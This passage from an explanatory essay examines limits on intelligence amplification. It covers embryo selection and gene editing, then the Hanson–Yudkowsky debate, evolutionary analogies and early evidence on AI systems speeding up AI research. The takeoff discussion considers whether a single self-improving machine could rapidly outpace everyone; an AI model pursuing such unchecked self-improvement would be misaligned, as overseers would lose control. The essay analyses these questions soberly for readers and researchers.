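Self-amplification has a more basic limit, because the embryos in the dish don't do science. All ten rounds depend on the same scientists and what they already know. The first people who could use their greater intelligence to improve the method would be born after the last round and would need 25 years to grow up and train. One cycle of self-amplification would therefore take about 30 years, slightly longer than an ordinary generation.

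A gain of 70 IQ points per generation would make up for the long time between generations. Two or three such generations would take less than a century and would count as an explosion in Good's looser sense. So the argument against this route can't rest on generation time alone. It also matters whether a genetic score would still predict intelligence so far outside the range of living people.

Farm animal breeding suggests that selection can change a trait a lot. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. But breeders could weigh grown birds in every generation and see when fast growth damaged legs and hearts. With embryos in a dish, nobody would find out how the intermediate generations would have developed. The score would also lose accuracy, because many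 of the variants it counts are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait. Each round of reproduction shuffles DNA and separates some of these pairs.

The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice, and seven of 630 embryos became pups. In 2025, a team in Oregon replaced the nuclei of donated human eggs with nuclei from skin cells, then fertilised the eggs. About 9% developed for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes the work of Conception, a company trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, as early-stage research. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm in 2033, and that birth would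 take only one round of making eggs or sperm, with no embryo selection.

### Rewriting many genes at once

Gene editing could add useful variants that neither parent has. Because thousands of variants each affect intelligence slightly, an editor would have to change many sites in the same embryo, which biologists call multiplex editing. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, it would take 35 edits to match Nucleus's claim and 350 to add 70 points.

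Nobody knows which edits to make. Marker variants are good enough for choosing an embryo, because the embryo inherits the marker as part of a stretch of chromosome that usually includes the causal variant. But editing only the marker has no effect. If one in five of the chosen variants were causal, 100 edits would add 4 points instead of 20.

Researchers have made dozens of edits to a single animal genome. In 2015, George Church's group disabled all 62 copies of a viral sequence in pig cells, and in 2024 surgeons in Boston gave a patient a kidney from a pig with 69 edits. Most of those edits disabled near-identical copies of one sequence, so a few molecular guides could find them all. Editing a hundred different variants would take roughly a hundred guides. Researchers also edited the pig cells first and then cloned animals from the cells that had turned out well, which would be illegal with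 people in most countries.

Even one edit can cause serious damage. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut a single gene in human embryos. About half of the breaks were not repaired, and embryos then lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors can change a letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Doctors in Philadelphia used one in 2025 to treat a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder, but they changed only one letter, mainly in liver cells. An error in an embryo can affect every organ and pass to the child's descendants. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a serious error, only about 37% of embryos would have no serious errors after 100 edits.

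The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV, but he didn't reproduce the natural protective variant, and the edits seem to have differed between cells. As far as anyone knows, nobody has had a child from an embryo edited for intelligence. Editing genes in an adult's brain would avoid the 25-year wait, but many of the relevant genes have much of their effect while the brain is forming.

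Both editing and selection could also change other traits unintentionally. Carmi Lab warns that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ are correlated with risks of anorexia and autism. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* finds the link with autism even between siblings. The sibling with the higher genetic score for autism tended to have slightly higher general ability at 16. By contrast, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a forum post about a study by the screening company Herasight, claims that choosing the smartest embryo generally means choosing better mental health too. Both could be right about small differences within the normal range, since autism is only one condition among many, but neither shows what would happen to someone 70 points above that range.

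### What parents can buy

Of all these methods, only simple embryo selection is on sale. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus offer polygenic selection (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*), though not all of them sell intelligence scores. One woman said she had paid Nucleus about $10,000 (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*), and WYSU (2026) reports prices of up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, has claimed gains of more than six IQ points (Truthout, *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*).

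Independent assessments are much less favourable. A week before Nucleus announced its new score, the advertising industry's National Advertising Division recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. According to Freedom Bunker, the division found that Nucleus's evidence "failed to establish the accuracy" of such a choice. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told WYSU that current evidence does not support its accuracy or safety, especially for complicated traits such as IQ.

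The critics and the company are partly answering different questions. Selecting by score can raise the average result even if the score often fails to identify the most intelligent of ten siblings. No one has confirmed even the average gain in selected children, because the oldest children from polygenic screening are only about six. The evidence so far comes from adults conceived in the usual way.

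### What the law allows

In the United States, no federal law stops parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard of accuracy for these predictions, and little forces companies to reveal the studies behind their scores. But since December 2015, Congress has used annual funding laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo.

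European law is stricter on both. The Oviedo Convention, which about 30 European countries have ratified, allows predictive genetic tests only for health purposes and forbids deliberate changes to the genomes of descendants. Britain and Germany have not ratified it but have their own restrictions. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, and German clinics may test them only when there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. EU rules also forbid trials of gene therapies that would alter a person's inheritable DNA.

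National bans don't fully stop embryo selection, because couples can send their embryos' DNA data abroad. In December 2025, *The Guardian* reported that some British couples had asked their clinics for the raw data and sent it to Herasight in the United States for scoring.

### Ethics as a speed limit

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. On this view, choosing an embryo is much like choosing a good school, and refusing to choose also does harm if it leaves children worse off. Shulman and Bostrom add that everyone else would benefit too, because scientific progress depends heavily on human ability.

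A geneticist writing in Truthout objects that selection treats disabled lives as less worth living and that five-figure prices would limit any advantage to the rich. Carmi Lab notes that early twentieth-century eugenics led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. Parents who choose freely are not doing what governments did then, but inequality is a serious problem if the method works. If it doesn't, companies are charging hopeful parents large sums for very little.

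Consent and safety do more to limit the speed. An embryo cannot consent to an experiment, and the result is irreversible. Some harms, such as mental illness or infertility, might not appear until adulthood. Responsible researchers would therefore have to follow the first heavily edited or repeatedly selected children for at least 20 years before offering the method widely, and a cautious society would want them to follow the next generation too. Each major change to the method would need a similar wait, so testing alone could take a human generation.

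Public opinion may change faster than that. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, surveys have found that between 13% and 28% of people approve of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF before 1978, when the first IVF baby was born and approval rose sharply. But a healthy newborn was enough to show that IVF worked, whereas it would take decades to show that a method meant to produce better scientists had done so.

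## What does the human case show about machines that improve themselves?

Children born through a better way of choosing embryos for intelligence would have to grow up before they could help find the next improvement. A program that improves programs could start on its next version the same day. People who study AI have therefore looked to human history for clues about how fast such a program would improve. They agree on much of the history but draw very different conclusions from it.

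### Better minds or more minds

Yudkowsky notes that people developed farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains. A machine could use its discoveries to give itself a larger, faster or better-designed mind. If better minds also contribute more than extra minds, growth rates from human history will be much too low for machines.

Human brains broadly kept the same design, but the value of better minds is harder to establish. Yudkowsky thinks a given amount of computing power achieves the least when it is used to run more minds, more when it makes minds larger or faster, and the most when it improves how they work. He points out that no number of chimpanzees could do one person's intellectual work, and that hiring more programmers rarely shortens a project in proportion.

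He admits there is little solid evidence on how intelligence grows with brain size. Among living people the gains look modest, since a brain 50% larger might add 13 or 14 IQ points. His case therefore rests mostly on better design, about which human history offers the least evidence because people have never been able to try it.

Yudkowsky also expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck or to take off. Natural selection improved human brains from outside, under fairly steady pressure, whereas a self-improving machine looks for its own improvements. If it is too weak to find important ones, it stalls, and if it can find them, each makes the next easier to find. But Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time fits neither description, because that mind improves for a while and then levels off. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that returns don't diminish so sharply, so the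 comparison with chimpanzees is important to his argument.

### One machine or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may transform the world but doubts that one machine could do it alone. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an argument the two began on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson observes that world growth has risen sharply and stayed high only three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other influences on growth had no such effect. He thinks all three changes came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that the gains were more widely spread each time.

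He adds that research on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. A machine's ability to redesign itself would be a new influence on growth and might matter, but one more influence is unlikely to let a single machine outrun everyone else. Being able to change your own design also doesn't mean you know which changes would help.

Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the technology unusually well, yet his team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually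 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools improved too little of the work. Copying and pasting text saves typing, but the brain still has to think of a good argument. If a team makes its tools 50% better and those tools account for 5% of its performance, the team improves by only 2.5%. If they account for half, it improves by 25%.

Even the larger figure isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. If a team that is 25% better can make its tools another 25% better, it gains a further 12.5%, then about 6%, and ends up roughly 59% better than it began. With the smaller share, the total gain is about 2.6%. Growth continues only if each gain produces another at least as large, as in Fermi's reactor. Yudkowsky expects machines to sustain such growth because they could improve the thinking as well as the typing.

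The two men disagree less about speed than this suggests. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson predicted that the next jump in growth would make the economy double every week to month, whereas world output took 19 years to double before 2019. They mainly disagree about whether one project could pull far ahead. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%.

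Yudkowsky also objects to using farming and industry as precedents, because other forecasters choose different ones and get different answers. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, relies on the steady improvement of computer chips. Hanson prefers economic concepts because researchers have tested them on many familiar cases. Yudkowsky answers that all those cases involved human minds, so they can't show what happens when the minds themselves change.

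I would put limited weight on either side's historical arguments. There are only three changes in growth to draw on, and the early data can't establish whether they were separate jumps. Hanson himself calls them a "useful, if weak" guide.

How widely improvements spread may matter more than any precedent. Yudkowsky notes that new ideas cross borders, which lets poorer countries catch up, but genes for better hominin brains never reached chimpanzees. Machines would be more like countries if developers published or copied one another's methods, and more like separate species if each kept its methods secret.

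Chollet and Chiang also doubt that a lone machine could set off an intelligence explosion, because they think intelligence grows in civilisations and not in single minds. The human record supports this view of people. If it also holds for machines, Good's single machine is less plausible and large populations of machines matter more. A million machines that share what they learn would be closer to a civilisation than to an isolated genius, so this view doesn't rule out an explosion among them.

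### The gap between humans and chimpanzees

Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years of the two lineages separating, much faster than earlier animals had improved. If a few changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, a few changes to a machine might too.

Yudkowsky adds that if each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous and none has left the rest far behind, but humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence. He accepts that selection on hominin brains probably became stronger over time, so rapid progress doesn't prove that improvements became easier to find.

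Humans did have close competitors, which weakens the argument from the lack of rivals. Neanderthals survived until about 40,000 years ago, and other hominins also lived alongside *Homo sapiens*. Our ancestors may have replaced or absorbed them through small advantages in numbers, tools or social contacts. The gap between humans and other living species is wide partly because these closer relatives died out.

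Paul Christiano offers a different explanation for the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that evolution favoured whatever helped individual chimpanzees to leave descendants, rather than the ability to invent technology, do science or build on one another's knowledge. An individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains enormously. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but that selection barely favoured. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes as they go along and usefulness to rise smoothly.

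In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo finds this argument plausible but far from convincing. He considers three reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced culture and gives rough odds that each is the most important.

| Explanation | Ngo's odds |
|---|---|
| Evolution didn't directly select for cultural skills | 45% |
| Cultural skills are of little use without near-human abilities in other areas | 40% |
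| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those abilities | 15% |

The first explanation in the table fits Christiano's view best. Language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts what they hear, which makes it hard for selection to get language started. But Ngo points out that chimpanzees and other animals help one another, often beginning with relatives, so selection can overcome such problems.

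The other two explanations would make sudden progress more likely, because a skill could become valuable or achievable only when other abilities reached a certain level. Accurate copying may work like this. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain takes an average of ten attempts to break. At 95% it takes 20, and at 99% it takes 100. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make a skill last much longer. Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations also support this explanation, since knowledge grew rapidly in them only when copying was accurate enough.

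Ngo also questions whether AI developers would notice every simple but powerful change. Many researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in 1969. Developers leave most of a modern system's design to an automatic training process, which they understand poorly. If they train the system on tasks that are easy to score and hope other abilities follow, they could overlook something important, much as evolution did.

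In the discussion below the post, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys by always choosing those that make the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect smoother progress than in human evolution, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting similar jumps. If chimpanzees lack culture because evolution overlooked it, AI developers may avoid the same mistake. But if culture becomes useful only above a threshold, developers could aim for usefulness from the start and still see sudden jumps.

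### Did culture open a channel only once?

Quintin Pope thinks the human leap had a specific cause that AI development largely lacks. As he explains in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Its offspring inherit its genes, which change slowly. Culture let humans pass some of their learning on directly, and progress sped up because so much learning had previously been lost.

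He illustrates the difference with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the culture, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figure is very uncertain because a change in a brain is hardly equivalent to a generation of selection. But if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still move about 100 times as fast.

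According to Pope, AI training avoids this waste. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they keep the result. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would add little. If every model used four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest. Pope still thinks AI could improve quickly by doing AI research or collecting its own training data. He expects this change to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and he thinks evidence from AI itself is a better guide to it than the human case.

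Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replies that the rise of culture is too poorly understood to support such a confident conclusion. Animals already had ways to pass on more than genes, including imitation, parental teaching and the conditions in the womb. In parts of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. If animals had such a good basis for imitation, it is odd that they failed to pass on so much of what they learned.

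Perhaps animals could already pass on enough information to one another but had nothing worth passing on. Kulveit imagines a spell that greatly improves survival but works only if someone repeats it exactly. For a long time nothing happens, until one person stumbles on the right words and everyone copies them. Some early piece of culture, such as a flexible form of language, might have worked like this. The leap would then have come from a discovery rather than from an increase in how much could be passed on, and AI might still make discoveries of that kind.

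Kulveit is right that the cause remains uncertain, and this weakens Pope's claim that AI forecasters can learn nothing from evolution. Pope's narrower point holds up better, because training doesn't discard nearly everything a model has learned. But some learning is still lost. Kulveit notes that if someone explained something new to GPT-4, it wouldn't know it in the next conversation. A system that could keep and share such lessons might gain a good deal.

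### How far past the threshold are we?

Hanson also thinks culture explains the gap with chimpanzees. He argues that culture brings only small benefits until enough other conditions are in place, and very large ones after that. Humans could therefore have come to dominate without a great advance in brain design. If that threshold can be crossed only once, machines can't repeat the leap by crossing it again.

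Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just past the threshold, perhaps 1% of the way beyond it rather than 99%. People can talk, but they can't hand over a complete skill or make a thousand copies of Einstein who share their thoughts. The difference in speed between computers and speech supports him. A computer sending ten billion bits a second could transfer a copy of a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, while human speech, at 39 bits a second, would take about 6,500 years to convey the same amount of data.

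Much of that extra capacity might be of little use, however. Yudkowsky allows that going from no shared knowledge to a little could matter more than going from a little to nearly all of it. A group gains more from learning to make fire than from later hearing the instructions a thousand times faster. But he also cites printing, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, even though people had long been sharing knowledge by then. That is some evidence that better communication continues to bring large gains, but China had printing for centuries without an industrial revolution, so printing can't be the only cause.

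He also doubts that better communication alone would be enough. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years. Individual ability and shared knowledge depend on each other, so it is hard to say how much of the human advantage came from each.

### What software escapes

Software avoids several of the limits that slowed people down, but other limits may take their place.

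| Limit on people | How software differs | What might slow it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy a trained mind | Developers can copy a trained model exactly | Every running copy needs chips and electricity |
| People can't redesign their own brains | Developers can change a model's code, data and training, and the model may help | They often can't predict what a change will do, so they have to test it |
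| A generation takes about 25 years | Developers can train a new version in weeks or months | Large experiments, training runs and new chip factories take time |
| Most of what a person learns dies with them | Developers can store a model indefinitely | The model may not keep what it works out while in use |

Short turns are a large advantage. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that adds 0.1% an hour is much better than one that multiplies your money by 100 in a year, if you can keep reinvesting. Over a year, the hourly gains multiply the money by more than 6,000. A machine would therefore do better to make many quick changes to its code than to wait for a new generation of chips. But if each change needs a month of testing, the machine gets only 12 turns a year. Ord's result also implies that any minimum length of turn rules out infinite growth, though not an explosion in Good's looser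 sense.

Ideas may also become harder to find, as they seem to have done in the wider economy. Charles Jones's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and that the amount of research they do rises in proportion to the quality of their software, *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(λ−β)

where λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work and β is higher if new ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, a λ of 1 and a β of 3, doubling the quality of the software would cut its growth rate to a quarter. AI software may be much easier to improve than the economy, so the values for AI research could be quite different. The formula also leaves out computing power for experiments, which better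 software can't supply by itself.

### Early evidence from AI research

AI systems now help with AI research, which gives more direct evidence about self-improving machines than comparisons with chimpanzees or ploughs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes much of the company's code, but faster coding does not necessarily speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast, because choosing experiments, running them and judging the results would take as long as before.

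Outside measurements don't clearly show runaway improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This speedup doesn't establish a feedback loop, because more computing power or more researchers could also cause it.

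The steady progress so far fits Hanson's expectations better than it fits a sudden breakthrough, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky. People still direct most of the work, so AI is not yet running the self-improvement loop he describes. Epoch's points have no natural scale, so a steady rise in the index could correspond to an acceleration in what the systems can do. Steady progress might also depend on AI's help if ideas are getting harder to find.

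The next few years should provide a better test. If AI systems come to lead most research and progress still doesn't speed up, the likely reasons will be scarce computing power, slow experiments or new ideas getting harder to find. If progress accelerates without a matching increase in chips and staff, machines will have started using their discoveries to improve their own minds, which people never could.
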